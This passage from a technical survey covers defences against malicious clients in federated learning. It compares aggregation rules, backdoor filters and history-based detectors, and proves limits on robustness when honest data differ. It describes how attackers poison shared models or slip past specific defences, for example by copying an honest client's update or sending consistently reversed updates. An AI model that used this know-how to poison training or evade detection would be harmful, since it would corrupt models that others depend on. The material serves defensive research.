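FoolsGold also penalizes honest clients whose data are similar. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with images assigned to clients at random. The backdoor worked 100% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images was 52.3%, compared with 92.2% for averaging without an attack. On Reddit comments, where each client had a different user's writing, FoolsGold stopped the backdoor completely and barely reduced accuracy. It therefore works best when data differ between clients, which is when Krum and the median have the most trouble. But a real federation may contain twenty similar city hospitals and one children's hospital, and FoolsGold would then penalize the twenty.

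### Rewarding agreement with the combined update

The Shapley value, the measure of contribution discussed earlier, normally requires a validation set, because the server has to measure how well each subset of clients performs. Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Driven Rewards to Guarantee Fairness in Collaborative Machine Learning*, replace performance with agreement. For a set of clients $S$, let $u_S$ be the combination of their updates after the server has scaled them all to the same length, and let $N$ be the set of all $n$ clients. The value of $S$ and the score of client $i$ are

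$$v(S) = \cos(u_S, u_N), \qquad \phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The number of subsets doubles with each additional client, so in practice $\cos(u_i, u_N)$, which is much faster to compute, replaces the exact score. If two clients send identical updates and a third sends an update at right angles to theirs, the exact scores are 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, and the substitutes are 0.89, 0.89 and 0.45. Both methods give the third client about half as much credit as each of the others.

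The score is meant to reward clients for the quality of their contributions, so it suits low-quality clients better than determined attackers. Noise lowers an update's agreement with the total, but a specialist's update agrees even less. Suppose eight clients send the same update, and a ninth sends that update plus perpendicular noise of equal length. The tenth is a specialist with good data from a different class, and its update is at right angles to the rest. Their cosine similarities to the total are 0.99, 0.76 and 0.11. A server that uses the score to find poor data will therefore exclude the specialist before the noisy client.

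The score is also reliable only if the sum of the updates points in a useful direction. If four of ten clients send the correct update and the other six send its reverse, the sum is reversed too. The malicious clients then score 1 and the honest ones −1.

### When honest clients differ

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives a simple example in which these rules fail without any attacker. Apart from one client, half of the clients hold the value +1 and half hold −1. The average is close to 0, but no client's value is close to the average.

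With 51 clients at +1 and 50 at −1, the median is +1. If $b = 20$, Krum scores each client by summing the squared distances to its 79 nearest neighbours. A client at +1 has 50 neighbours at distance 0 and 29 at a squared distance of 4, for a score of 116. A client at −1 has 49 and 30, for a score of 120. Krum picks the lowest score, so it also returns +1, and the result does not reflect the data of the 50 honest clients at −1. If those clients are always in the slight minority, the model never learns from them.

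The trimmed mean handles this example because it removes 20 values from each end and averages the remaining 61, 31 of one value and 30 of the other, to get 0.016. It fails when fewer clients are unusual. Suppose 15 of 100 clients have a rare class that moves a parameter to 1, while the others leave it at 0. The ordinary mean is 0.15, but a trimmed mean with $b = 20$ discards all 15 and returns 0.

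Karimireddy and colleagues then trained a model on MNIST with 20 honest clients and no attackers. They made each digit rarer than the one before. In the non-IID version, clients held different digits. Test accuracy was:

| Combining rule | IID | Non-IID |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.79% | 98.75% |
| Krum | 97.95% | 89.90% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72% | 80.36% |
| Geometric median | 98.62% | 82.60% |
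| Centred clipping | 98.78% | 98.78% |

These figures understate the damage. Karimireddy and colleagues explain that a model with accuracy below 90% here has learned only the two or three most common digits. The test images must therefore have been unbalanced too, since a model that recognizes only three digits could get only about 30% right on a balanced test set.

Centred clipping starts from a guess at the average, pulls any update more than a distance $\tau$ from the guess back to that distance, and averages the results. It uses part of every client's update, which helps explain why it kept working. But the right $\tau$ depends on how much honest updates differ, which the server doesn't know.

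Differences between clients' data also weaken FLAME's clustering. If ten equal groups of clients each hold one class, a cluster of more than half the clients must include members of at least six groups, and the filter could exclude every client holding the other four classes. On CIFAR-10, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues found that the filter no longer detected poisoned models when the data were very non-IID. The noise still stopped the backdoor, and accuracy on ordinary inputs fell only from 91.9% to 91.0%. But they measured this in a round when the shared model was almost fully trained and had little left to learn from the excluded clients. Excluding the same classes from the first round onward could reduce accuracy much more.

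### Averaging before comparing

Karimireddy and colleagues propose a fix called bucketing. The server shuffles the clients, divides them into random groups of $s$, averages the updates within each group, and applies Krum or the median to these averages. In the plus-or-minus-one example with $s = 2$, about half of the pairs contain one client of each kind and average to 0, so the median is almost certain to be 0.

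Averaging $s$ independent updates divides their variance by $s$, so honest groups look more alike than honest clients do. But one malicious client can spoil a whole group, which can multiply the malicious share by $s$. Take 20 clients, 4 of them malicious:

| Group size $s$ | Number of groups | Most groups that can be bad | Chance of this in one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 (20%) | certain |
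| 2 | 10 | 4 (40%) | 69% |
| 3 | 7 | 4 (57%) | 47% |

With groups of three, the attacker controls a majority in nearly half of the rounds, although 80% of the clients are honest.

The server therefore needs a reliable upper bound on the share of malicious clients before it can choose $s$. With bucketing, Krum's guarantee holds only if fewer than a quarter of the groups are bad, so when a fifth of the clients are malicious, even groups of two are too large. Bucketing also compares groups rather than individual clients, so the server can't identify which client in a bad group is responsible.

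In the MNIST test without attackers, using groups of two raised accuracy on non-IID data to 93.27% for Krum, 95.59% for the coordinate-wise median and 97.34% for the geometric median. All three were still less accurate than plain averaging.

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, object that bucketing leaves too much to chance. Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, replaces each update with the average of the $n-b$ updates closest to it, including itself:

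$$y_i = \frac{1}{n-b}\sum_{j=1}^{n-b} u_{i:j}$$

where $u_{i:j}$ is the $j$-th closest update to $u_i$. The server then applies Krum or another rule to the $y_i$. With 51 clients at +1, 50 at −1 and $b = 20$, each client at +1 averages 51 values of +1 and 30 of −1, which gives 0.26. Each client at −1 gets −0.23. Krum and the median now return 0.26 instead of 1.

The result depends on $b$. If the server sets $b = 45$ to be safe, the clients at +1 get 0.82, and mixing achieves little. Mixing also doesn't help a lone specialist such as the children's hospital. Among 100 clients with $b = 20$, each ordinary client averages its 80 nearest updates, which never include the hospital's.

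To measure robustness, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues use a number $\kappa$: the squared distance between a rule's output and the honest average is at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates. They prove that mixing changes $\kappa$ to at most

$$\kappa' \le \frac{8b}{n-b}\,(\kappa + 1)$$

This bound is smaller than $\kappa$ only if $b$ is less than a ninth of $n$. With more malicious clients, mixing may still help, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

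Their experiments are well outside that range, with 4 malicious clients among 17. They divided MNIST with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 and tried five attacks on each rule. Accuracy under the most damaging attack was:

| Combining rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.19% | 36.10% | 70.07% |
| Geometric median | 57.86% | 39.83% | 75.27% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.48% | 42.80% | 75.20% |
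| Trimmed mean | 27.45% | 42.80% | 79.04% |

Mixing gave the highest accuracy with every aggregation rule, while bucketing lowered the geometric median's accuracy. But the best result was still 19 percentage points below the 98.03% that plain averaging reached without malicious clients. These accuracies are also somewhat inflated, because each is the highest reached at any point in training, and a server with no test data couldn't tell when to stop.

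### Comparing clients that hold the same classes

An update from a children's hospital looks less unusual when compared with those from other children's hospitals. *BoBa* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimates which classes each client's data contains and compares the client's update with those from clients that share these classes.

The estimate comes from the last layer of the network. For each class $c$, the server adds up the entries of the client's update that feed the output for that class. After one training step, this sum is proportional to

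$$h_c = \sum_j (y_{jc} - p_{jc})\,o_j$$

where $y_{jc}$ is 1 if example $j$ has label $c$ and 0 otherwise, $p_{jc}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$, and $o_j$ is the total input to the last layer, which is never negative in the networks they consider. An untrained ten-class model gives every class a probability of 0.1. If $o_j$ is the same for all examples, a client with only sevens has an average of 0.9 for class 7 and −0.1 for every other class. A client with equal numbers of ones and sevens has 0.4 for both. The server counts a class as present if its sum exceeds a threshold.

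The server then forms one cluster for each class. Clients with several classes join several clusters, and the server removes some memberships so that clusters have similar sizes and clients belong to similar numbers of them. Within a cluster, the server uses the similarity of the updates to cast votes on each client's behalf, one for each of its nearest neighbours, up to half the cluster size. A client that receives $K$ votes across its clusters gets a trust score proportional to $e^K$, so a client with three fewer votes than another has about a twentieth of its score. The server also ignores clients whose score was below the median in the previous round.

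The method requires most clients in each cluster to be honest, which is stricter than requiring an honest majority overall. Suppose 5 of 50 clients are malicious and only 4 honest clients have a certain rare class. If all 5 malicious clients claim to have that class, they are the majority in its cluster. This claim is easy to make because the last layer reveals the labels a client trained on, whether or not they match the images. Wang and colleagues tested attackers that pretended to have every class, which gained them nothing because the server limits how many clusters a client can join. That attack differs from one in which all the attackers claim the same rare class.

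In the main tests, BoBa kept the success rate of four backdoor attacks below 1% on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. These conditions were mild because the researchers spread 60% of the data evenly over the clients, and the server picked 10 of 50 clients per round, on average only one of them malicious. BoBa also worked with other degrees of data skew and with up to almost 30% of clients malicious. The server held 60 clean examples for an additional comparison, but backdoors rarely succeeded even without them.

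### Learning what normal updates look like

*GShield* uses the first rounds of training to learn how much honest clients normally differ. During this safe phase, which lasts 5 to 15 rounds in the tests, the server computes the cosine similarities between the clients' last-layer gradients and splits the clients into two clusters. It treats the larger, denser cluster as honest and records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the similarities within it. Later, it accepts a client with similarity score $\text{sim}_i$ only if

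$$\frac{|\text{sim}_i - \mu|}{\sigma} \le z_\alpha$$

where $z_\alpha$ is a fixed threshold. With $\mu = 0.6$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and a threshold of 2, the server accepts scores from 0.4 to 0.8. It rejects a client at 0.2 for being too different and one at 0.95 for being too similar, so the rule combines the suspicions of Krum and FoolsGold.

The method assumes that no attacker is present in the safe phase. A group of hospitals that have vetted one another might accept this assumption, but the operator of an app that anyone can install can't rule out attackers on the first day. The experiments satisfied the assumption by introducing malicious clients only after the safe phase.

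The profile would be biased even if the assumption held. The server drops the smaller cluster in every safe round, although all the clients are honest, so the most unusual ones never contribute to $\mu$ or $\sigma$. The profile therefore underestimates how much honest clients differ. It also stays fixed after the safe phase, while honest updates can become more or less alike as the model improves.

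The tests covered only label flipping, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 and up to 25% of clients malicious. On CIC-Darknet2020, a network traffic dataset, with 25% of clients malicious and five safe rounds, the model trained with GShield still correctly classified 76.8% of examples from the attacked class. Models trained with Krum, the median, the trimmed mean or FLAME correctly classified almost none. With 15 safe rounds, GShield's figure was lower, at 62.3%. On Fashion-MNIST with 15 safe rounds, GShield scored only slightly higher than FLAME, at 94.0% compared with 93.7%.

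Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025), in *KeTS*, avoid comparing clients' updates altogether. They compare each client's update with its own previous one, so a specialist doesn't look suspicious merely because its data are unusual. Every client starts with a trust score of 1. If its new update points more than 90 degrees away from the last one, its score drops to 0 and the server never selects it again. Otherwise, the score falls by

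$$\beta\,\big[\,1 - \cos(u_i^t, u_i^{t-1}) + \|u_i^t - u_i^{t-1}\|\,\big]$$

with $\beta = 0.1$ in the experiments. The server estimates how the scores are distributed, looks for the gap below the highest group, and averages only the updates of the clients above it.

This method assumes that honest clients' updates are consistent from round to round and attackers' updates are erratic. The assumption held for the six attacks that Gangwal and colleagues tested, all of which recompute the harmful update in each round to do as much damage as possible. With 20 of 100 clients malicious, accuracy on MNIST stayed above 82%, compared with 83.8% for plain averaging without an attack. But an attacker can easily send consistent updates. If a client reverses its honest update in every round, the similarities and distances between its updates are exactly the same as if it had sent the honest ones.

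Honest clients' updates may also become less steady near the end of training, when random differences between batches make up more of each update. An accuracy of 83.8% is low for MNIST, which suggests that the model still had much to learn and that honest updates still had a clear direction. Trust scores can only fall, so an honest client with a similarity of 0.9 and a distance of 0.1 loses 0.02 per round and reaches 0 after 50 rounds, the length of the experiments.

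Gangwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses label flipping, since a client with the same wrong labels in every round sends consistent updates. They suggest adding the median or the trimmed mean to catch it, but both rules discard honest clients with unusual data.

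## What cannot be detected from updates alone

Every method in the previous section either lets some attackers through or discards some honest clients with unusual data. A better method can make fewer of these errors, but none can avoid them all, because an attacker and an honest client with unusual data can send the same update.

### One set of updates, two explanations

Karimireddy and colleagues point out that a server can't distinguish an attacker's unusual update from one sent by an honest client with unusual data, such as a children's hospital, even though it should ignore only the attacker's. In *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026) likewise assume that nothing separates malicious clients from honest ones with outlying losses.

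An example with numbers shows what this costs. Each of 100 clients sends a value for one parameter, and the server wants the average over the honest clients. It receives 80 zeros and 20 ones, and it knows that at most 20 clients are malicious. Two explanations fit:

- The 20 clients that sent 1 are malicious. The other 80 are honest, and the correct average is 0.
- The 20 clients that sent 1 are honest and have rare data, while 20 of those that sent 0 are malicious and imitate the majority. The honest clients are then 60 at 0 and 20 at 1, and the correct average is 0.25.

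The server has the same 100 numbers in both cases, so it has to give the same answer. If it answers 0, it may be wrong by 0.25. Answering 0.125 minimizes the worst-case error, because it is wrong by 0.125 in either case. More computing power doesn't help, and neither do more rounds if the clients keep sending the same values.

An attacker can manipulate the shared model without tampering with its update. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) studied systems in which each client has a personal model as well as the shared one. They proved that, for convex losses, if an attacker can steer the shared model to a target by sending false gradients that converge over time, the attacker can also get arbitrarily close to that target by training correctly on a made-up dataset. Such an attacker could hand over all its data, prove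 that it did every computation as instructed, and claim that the data are genuine. In content moderation, where people disagree about which words are abusive, the server may have no way to refute this claim. Farhadkhani and colleagues add that rejecting such data as outliers can amount to rejecting the views of minorities.

*Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026), a survey, still lists defences that separate malicious clients from legitimate minorities as future work.

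### Attackers that copy an honest client

Karimireddy and colleagues described an attack that exploits this ambiguity. All the malicious clients pick one honest client and send exact copies of its update. No test of a single update can reject the copies without also rejecting the original. The repetition does harm by giving that client's data too much influence.

The attacker chooses its target by watching honest clients' updates for about one pass through the data. It finds the direction in which they vary most and copies a client whose updates lie far out in that direction. An attacker without access to other clients' updates could probably get a similar effect by training normally on images of a single class.

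In the test, 20 honest clients and 5 malicious ones trained on MNIST. For the non-IID version, Karimireddy and colleagues sorted the images by digit before dividing them, so each honest client had only one or two digits. The last column adds bucketing, which averages random pairs of updates before applying the rule:

| Combining rule | IID | Non-IID | Non-IID with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.20% | 92.73% | 92.67% |
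| Krum | 90.36% | 37.33% | 53.15% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.80% | 64.27% | 78.60% |
| Geometric median | 92.92% | 78.93% | 91.17% |
| Centred clipping | 93.16% | 91.53% | 92.56% |

Plain averaging, which has no defence, did best. The copied update has 24% of the weight instead of 5%, but every other honest client keeps 4%, so the model still learns all ten digits. Krum scores each update by its distances to its 18 nearest neighbours. For the copied update, five of these distances are zero, which gives it a large advantage. If Krum keeps choosing it, the model trains on little other than one client's digits.

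FoolsGold reduces the weight of updates that are too similar, so it would detect six identical updates. But it can't distinguish the original from the five copies, and its formula would give all six a weight of 0. An attacker could therefore use FoolsGold to remove an honest client of its choice by copying that client's update.

### Measuring how much honest clients differ

If all honest clients sent identical updates and formed a majority, the server could take the most common update as correct. The more honest updates can differ, the further a malicious update can deviate without standing out. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) notes that robustness is unachievable without some limit on these differences.

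Recent theory usually sets this limit with two constants, $G$ and $B$. From here on, $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ the number of malicious ones (no longer a loss). Let $g_i$ be the gradient of client $i$'s loss at parameters $\theta$, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}$ the average loss over the honest clients, and $\bar g$ the gradient of that average loss. The assumption is that for every $\theta$,

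$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\|g_i-\bar g\|^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\|\bar g\|^2$$

The left side is the variance of the honest clients' gradients. At the best shared model, $\bar g$ is zero, so $G^2$ alone must bound the variance there. $B$ allows more variance when the model is far from its optimum. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, describe $G$ as a measure of how far the clients' own best models are from the shared one, and $B$ as a measure of how much their gradients differ in scale.

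Earlier theory bounded the variance of honest clients' gradients with $G$ alone. Allouah and colleagues show that this fails even for two honest clients that fit a straight line. Suppose one client's gradient is $\theta$ and the other's is always 0. Their average is $\theta/2$ and their variance is $\theta^2/4$, which has no upper bound, so no constant $G$ is large enough. But the variance always equals the square of the average gradient, so the assumption that includes $B$ holds with $G = 0$ and $B^2 = 1$.

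$B^2$ can be much larger. In the earlier example with ten orthogonal class gradients, if the classes are equally common and each client has data from only one class, the variance is nine times the squared length of the average gradient. With $G = 0$, this requires $B^2 = 9$.

### The breakdown point

Allouah and colleagues proved how these constants limit every possible algorithm. They assume that $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}$ is smooth and strongly convex, with a curvature of at least $\mu$ in every direction. Let $\varepsilon$ be the excess loss that an algorithm can guarantee, that is, the most by which $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}$ at its output exceeds the minimum. If $G > 0$, no algorithm can guarantee a finite $\varepsilon$ unless the malicious share $f/n$ is below $1/(2+B^2)$. Even below this limit, every algorithm has

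$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f\,G^2}{n-(2+B^2)f}$$

An algorithm's breakdown point is the largest share of malicious clients it can withstand. This is one half when $B = 0$, where the algorithm needs only an honest majority, and it falls as $B$ grows.

An example with three hospitals shows why an honest majority may not be enough. The hospitals are training a parameter $\theta$ that matters only for children's X-rays, and one of them is malicious. Hospital A's data favour $\theta = 0$, so it sends the gradient $\theta$. Hospital B treats only adults, so it sends 0 whatever $\theta$ is. Hospital C sends $\theta - z$, as if its data favoured $\theta = z$.

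If C is malicious, the honest hospitals are A and B, the same pair as in the straight-line example, with $G = 0$ and $B^2 = 1$. If A is malicious, the honest hospitals are B and C, which satisfy the same condition. The server has to choose between 0 and $z$ with no reason to prefer either, and $z$ can be as large as the attacker likes. Two of the three hospitals are honest, but only one of those two has any data on children. One malicious client in three is exactly the limit for $B^2 = 1$.

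The full proof has the same structure, with three groups of clients:

- $f$ clients have the loss $\frac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta - z\|^2$ and favour $z$.
- $f$ clients have the loss $\frac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ and favour 0.
- The remaining $n-2f$ clients have the loss $\frac{1}{2K}\|\theta\|^2$, which is nearly flat when $K$ is large.

Either the clients that favour $z$ are malicious, or the $f$ clients with the steep loss around 0 are. The average honest loss has the same curvature $c$ in both scenarios, and the two minima are a distance $D$ apart:

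$$c = \frac{f\alpha + (n-2f)/K}{n-f}, \qquad D = \frac{f\alpha\,\|z\|}{(n-f)\,c}$$

Any output is at least $D/2$ from one of the minima, so in that scenario its excess loss is at least $\frac{c}{2}\left(\frac{D}{2}\right)^2 = cD^2/8$. The rest of the proof makes this quantity as large as $G$ and $B$ permit. $B$ limits how much flatter the remaining clients' loss can be than the others', and $G$ limits how far away $z$ can be. Once $f/n$ reaches $1/(2+B^2)$, $K$ can grow without limit, and the proof lets $\|z\|^2$ grow in proportion, so the error is also unbounded. Below that point, $K$ has a maximum, which gives the formula for $\varepsilon$.

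With 100 clients and $B^2 = 1$, the breakdown point is one third and the denominator is $100 - 3f$. The fraction $f/(n-(2+B^2)f)$, which multiplies $G^2/(8\mu)$, takes these values:

| Malicious clients out of 100 | $B^2 = 0$ | $B^2 = 1$ | $B^2 = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 3.00 | no guarantee |
| 33 | 0.97 | 33.00 | no guarantee |

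For $B^2 = 1$, going from 20 malicious clients to 30 raises the minimum error sixfold, and three more raise it another elevenfold.

The example with 80 zeros and 20 ones meets the bound exactly. If a client that sends $v$ has loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - v)^2$, then $\mu = 1$, $B = 0$ and $G^2 = 0.1875$, the variance of 60 zeros and 20 ones. The formula gives $\frac{1}{8}\times\frac{20}{60}\times 0.1875 = 0.0078$, which equals the excess loss from answering 0.125.

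Allouah and colleagues also looked for a breakdown point in practice by training a linear classifier on MNIST with ten honest clients, one for each digit, and one to nine malicious clients that reversed their updates. They combined nearest-neighbour mixing with Krum, the trimmed mean and two kinds of median. All four combinations failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious. A breakdown point of one quarter corresponds to $B^2 = 2$, whereas the orthogonal example, with $B^2 = 9$, would put it at one eleventh. The rules may have done better than one eleventh because real class gradients aren't orthogonal and because reversing updates isn't the worst possible attack.

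### Whether a better rule could reduce the error

There is little room to reduce the error further. Allouah and colleagues proved that gradient descent with nearest-neighbour mixing reaches the minimum error up to a constant factor, though it breaks down at a smaller share of malicious clients than the theorem allows. Gaucher and colleagues reach the same order of error with a method related to centred clipping. They find it surprising that the server doesn't need to know which client sent each update. When clients send noisy gradients, however, the server does need to know this so that it can average out each client's noise over many rounds.

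Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, divide the error into an optimization error, which shrinks towards zero with more training, and a Byzantine error, which remains however long training lasts. To prove this, they construct two problems with different best models and a robust rule that returns the same result for both, so the server reaches the same model in each case and is wrong on at least one.

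Their bound depends on $\kappa$, the number from the previous section that limits how far a rule's output can be from the honest average. When $B = 0$, the worst rule with a given $\kappa$ leaves a final gradient whose squared length is at least of order $\kappa G^2$. With 20% of clients malicious, no rule can have $\kappa$ below 0.33. The formulas that Shi and colleagues list give 2.7 for the trimmed mean, 7.1 for the median and 8 for Krum. These three values are the lowest anyone has proved for these rules, which may do better on real data. They also designed methods that train about as fast as their theory allows, but the Byzantine error stays the same.

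Ruan and colleagues extended the result to $B > 0$, where the remaining error is on the order of $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$. Having each client send a running average of its recent gradients removes the error from random batches, but not the error from differences between clients. They also trained on MNIST with 17 honest clients, a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 and no attackers, and the robust rules still did noticeably worse than plain averaging.

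The server also pays for attackers that it merely suspects. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) considers a server that allows for $\hat f$ malicious clients when there are really $f$. For any rule that is robust against $\hat f$ malicious clients, there are losses for which training either never starts or leaves an average squared gradient of at least

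$$\frac{\hat f\,G^2}{n-f-\hat f}$$

If 10 of 100 clients are malicious, this bound is $0.125\,G^2$ when the server allows for 10, $0.5\,G^2$ when it allows for 30 and $0.8\,G^2$ when it allows for 40. In the construction behind the bound, the malicious clients behave exactly like honest ones, so the whole error comes from the server's allowance for malicious clients.

### What the theorems leave open

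These theorems limit the learned model's worst-case error, but they don't predict how often a detector will catch a particular attack. A client that multiplies its update by 100 is easy to spot even when honest clients differ a lot, so a method can detect such attacks very reliably without contradicting any theorem.

Learning a good model and identifying attackers are also separate tasks. In the example with 100 numbers, a server that outputs 0.125 limits its error without flagging any client as malicious. The copying attack barely affects a plain average, but even given that five of the six identical updates are malicious, the server could identify the honest one only by chance.

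The lower bound on the error disappears when $G = 0$, which means every honest client's gradient is zero at the best shared model. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that this typically holds for very large models, which have enough parameters to fit every honest client's data at once. Honest gradients then become more alike as training goes on, and attackers stand out more. Under this assumption, Karimireddy and colleagues prove convergence to the true optimum if $B^2 < 1/(60\,c\,\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the malicious share and $c$ is a constant of the rule. This condition is strict, since $B^2$ must be below 0.17 when $c = 1$ and a tenth of the clients are malicious. In their tests, $B^2$ fell as they made the network wider.

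However, a large model doesn't solve the whole problem. The three hospitals have $G = 0$, yet the server still can't choose between A and C. The theorems also measure error only on honest clients' data. A backdoor that changes the model's answers only on stamped images adds nothing to this error, so a model can reach the true optimum and still contain a backdoor.

$B$ may matter less than the worst case suggests. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, derived the differences between gradients from a statistical model instead of assuming a bound. For linear regression, the part that corresponds to $B^2$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the number of new examples each client uses per round. With enough examples, training converges for any malicious share below one half, up to an error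 that depends on how much the clients' true parameters differ.

But Toso and colleagues assume that every honest client's inputs vary equally in all directions. This excludes Hospital B, which has no children's X-rays, however many examples it uses. Their result is therefore encouraging for clients that have the same kinds of input but different outputs for them, though it doesn't cover clients that lack whole classes.

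A deployed server can't calculate its own breakdown point either, because the breakdown point depends on $G$ and $B$. These describe only the honest clients, so calculating them requires knowing which clients are honest.

### What trusted data changes

Ruan and colleagues note that their theory does not cover methods that score clients with clean server data. The impossibility argument requires the server to have the same information in both scenarios. A trusted dataset lets the server tell them apart using evidence that no client controls. If the server in the three-hospital example has some children's X-rays, it can calculate the loss at 0 and at $z$ and choose whichever has the lower loss, even if several more malicious hospitals join C. This is why the loss-based clustering of Kritharakis and colleagues needs only one honest client besides the server.

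The data don't have to be good enough to train a model. In the example with 100 numbers, the server has to choose between averages of 0 and 0.25, so it can pick the right one if its own estimate is off by less than 0.125.

The drawback is that the result now depends on the bias in the server's data. If the server's children's X-rays come from a region where the best value is close to $z$, it will favor an attacker at C over an honest hospital at A. If it has only adults' X-rays, its loss is the same at 0 and $z$, so the data does not help.

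A server without trusted data needs some other reason to prefer one explanation. FoolsGold assumes that attackers resemble one another more than honest clients do, and GShield assumes that nobody attacks in the first rounds. To resolve the disagreement between A and C without such an assumption, the server would need information beyond their updates from a single round, such as a record of each client's behavior over time or evidence about the data behind its update.

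## Following each client over many rounds

If a children's hospital sends an unusual update in one round, its next update will probably be unusual in much the same way. By comparing each client's updates with its own past ones, the server can accept a steady difference and look for changes that honest training wouldn't cause. KeTS, described earlier, does this most simply, by comparing each update with the client's previous one. But honest updates also change as the shared model improves, so a better test would allow for the change expected from training.

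### FLDetector

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, predict each client's next update and measure how far off the prediction is. They start from an honest client that computes one gradient on all its data per round. Its gradient changes only because the shared model has changed, and the change follows an exact rule:

$$g_i^t = g_i^{t-1} + H_i^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

Here $g_i^t$ is the gradient that client $i$ sends in round $t$, $w_t$ is the shared model, and $H_i^t$ is the average curvature of the client's loss between the two models. Curvature is how fast the gradient changes as the parameters change. For example, if a client's loss is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - v)^2$, its gradient is $\theta - v$ and its curvature is 1, so when $\theta$ rises by 0.3, the gradient also rises by 0.3, whatever $v$ is.

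The server can't calculate $H_i^t$ without the client's data, so it uses an estimate:

1. It looks at how the combined update changed as the model moved over the last 10 rounds. From this, a standard optimization method called L-BFGS estimates a single curvature $\hat H^t$ for all clients.
2. It predicts each client's update as $\hat g_i^t = g_i^{t-1} + \hat H^t (w_t - w_{t-1})$.
3. It measures the distance between the prediction and the update it received, then divides by the sum of these distances over all clients.
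4. It averages the result over the last 10 rounds to get the client's suspicion score.
5. It checks whether the scores form more than one cluster, using the gap statistic, which compares their clustering with that of random numbers. If they do, it splits the clients into two clusters and flags the one with the higher average score.
6. It removes the flagged clients and restarts training.

Detection begins in round 50 because the first few dozen rounds can be unstable.

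The curvature term lets FLDetector catch clients that reverse their honest update in every round, because reversed updates change in the wrong direction when the model moves. KeTS misses these clients. Suppose all clients have the same data, a share $m$ of them reverse their updates, and the server uses plain averaging. The reversed updates shrink the combined update, so the server estimates the curvature as $(1-2m)H$ instead of $H$. Its prediction is off by $2m\,\|H(w_t - w_{t-1})\|$ for an honest client and by $(2-2m)\,\|H(w_t - w_{t-1})\|$ for a malicious one. With 28% of clients malicious, the factors are 0.56 and 1.44. At 50% they are equal, and beyond that honest clients have the larger error. FLDetector needs an honest majority in this case, even though it compares each client with its own past.

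FLDetector was usually more accurate when the server combined updates by Krum, the median or the trimmed mean. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these rules improve the curvature estimate by limiting the attackers' effect on the combined update.

They also present a proof that clients with reversed updates have higher expected scores than honest ones. The theorem assumes IID data, and the proof contains a sign error. The proof adds the client's gradients from two successive rounds, which would be correct if the client had reversed only the second. If the client reversed both, the proof should subtract them, which leaves a much smaller margin.

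### Unusual clients and shared curvature

FLDetector predicts all clients' updates equally well if their losses have the same curvature, even if their best models are far apart. But clients can also differ in curvature, and the server uses one curvature estimate for all of them.

Suppose ten hospitals train a parameter that matters only for children's X-rays. Nine treat only adults, so their gradients for this parameter are always 0. The tenth is a children's hospital, whose loss has a curvature of 1, so the average curvature is 0.1. When the parameter moves by 1, the server predicts that every hospital's gradient will change by 0.1. The prediction is off by 0.1 for each adult hospital, whose gradient doesn't change, and by 0.9 for the children's hospital, whose gradient changes by 1. The children's hospital accounts for half of the total error, and each of the others for about 6%.

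In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, 28% of clients were malicious and every client took part in every round. On FEMNIST, with 300 writers as clients and the median as the combining rule, FLDetector made no errors under any of four attacks. On CIFAR-10 with $q = 0.5$, an untargeted attack cut the model's accuracy under the median rule from 65.8% to 27.8%, and removing the flagged clients restored it to 65.9%. The hardest attack to detect was A Little Is Enough, which keeps malicious updates small enough to get past robust combining rules. On CIFAR-10, FLDetector flagged 15% of honest clients and missed 7% of malicious ones under this attack. FLDetector also became less accurate once the clients' data differed too much, at a point that depended on the attack.

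### Separating low-quality clients from malicious ones

FLDetector sorts clients into only two groups, so it may class a client with poor data as an attacker. *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (Gupta, Luo and colleagues, 2022) presents MUD-HoG, a method that tries to identify low-quality clients separately and keep using their data. MUD-HoG also separates untargeted attackers from targeted ones.

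The server keeps two records of each client. The short history is the average of its last three updates, which smooths out random variation between rounds. The long history is the sum of all its updates so far, which should reveal a goal that the client pursues throughout training. The server then takes four steps, each time considering only the clients that remain:

| Step | What the server compares | Which clients it picks out | Verdict |
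|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short histories | Those more than 90 degrees from the median history | Untargeted attackers that reverse their updates |
| 2 | Short histories | Those in the smaller cluster that lie beyond the largest gap in distance from the larger cluster's median | Untargeted attackers that add noise |
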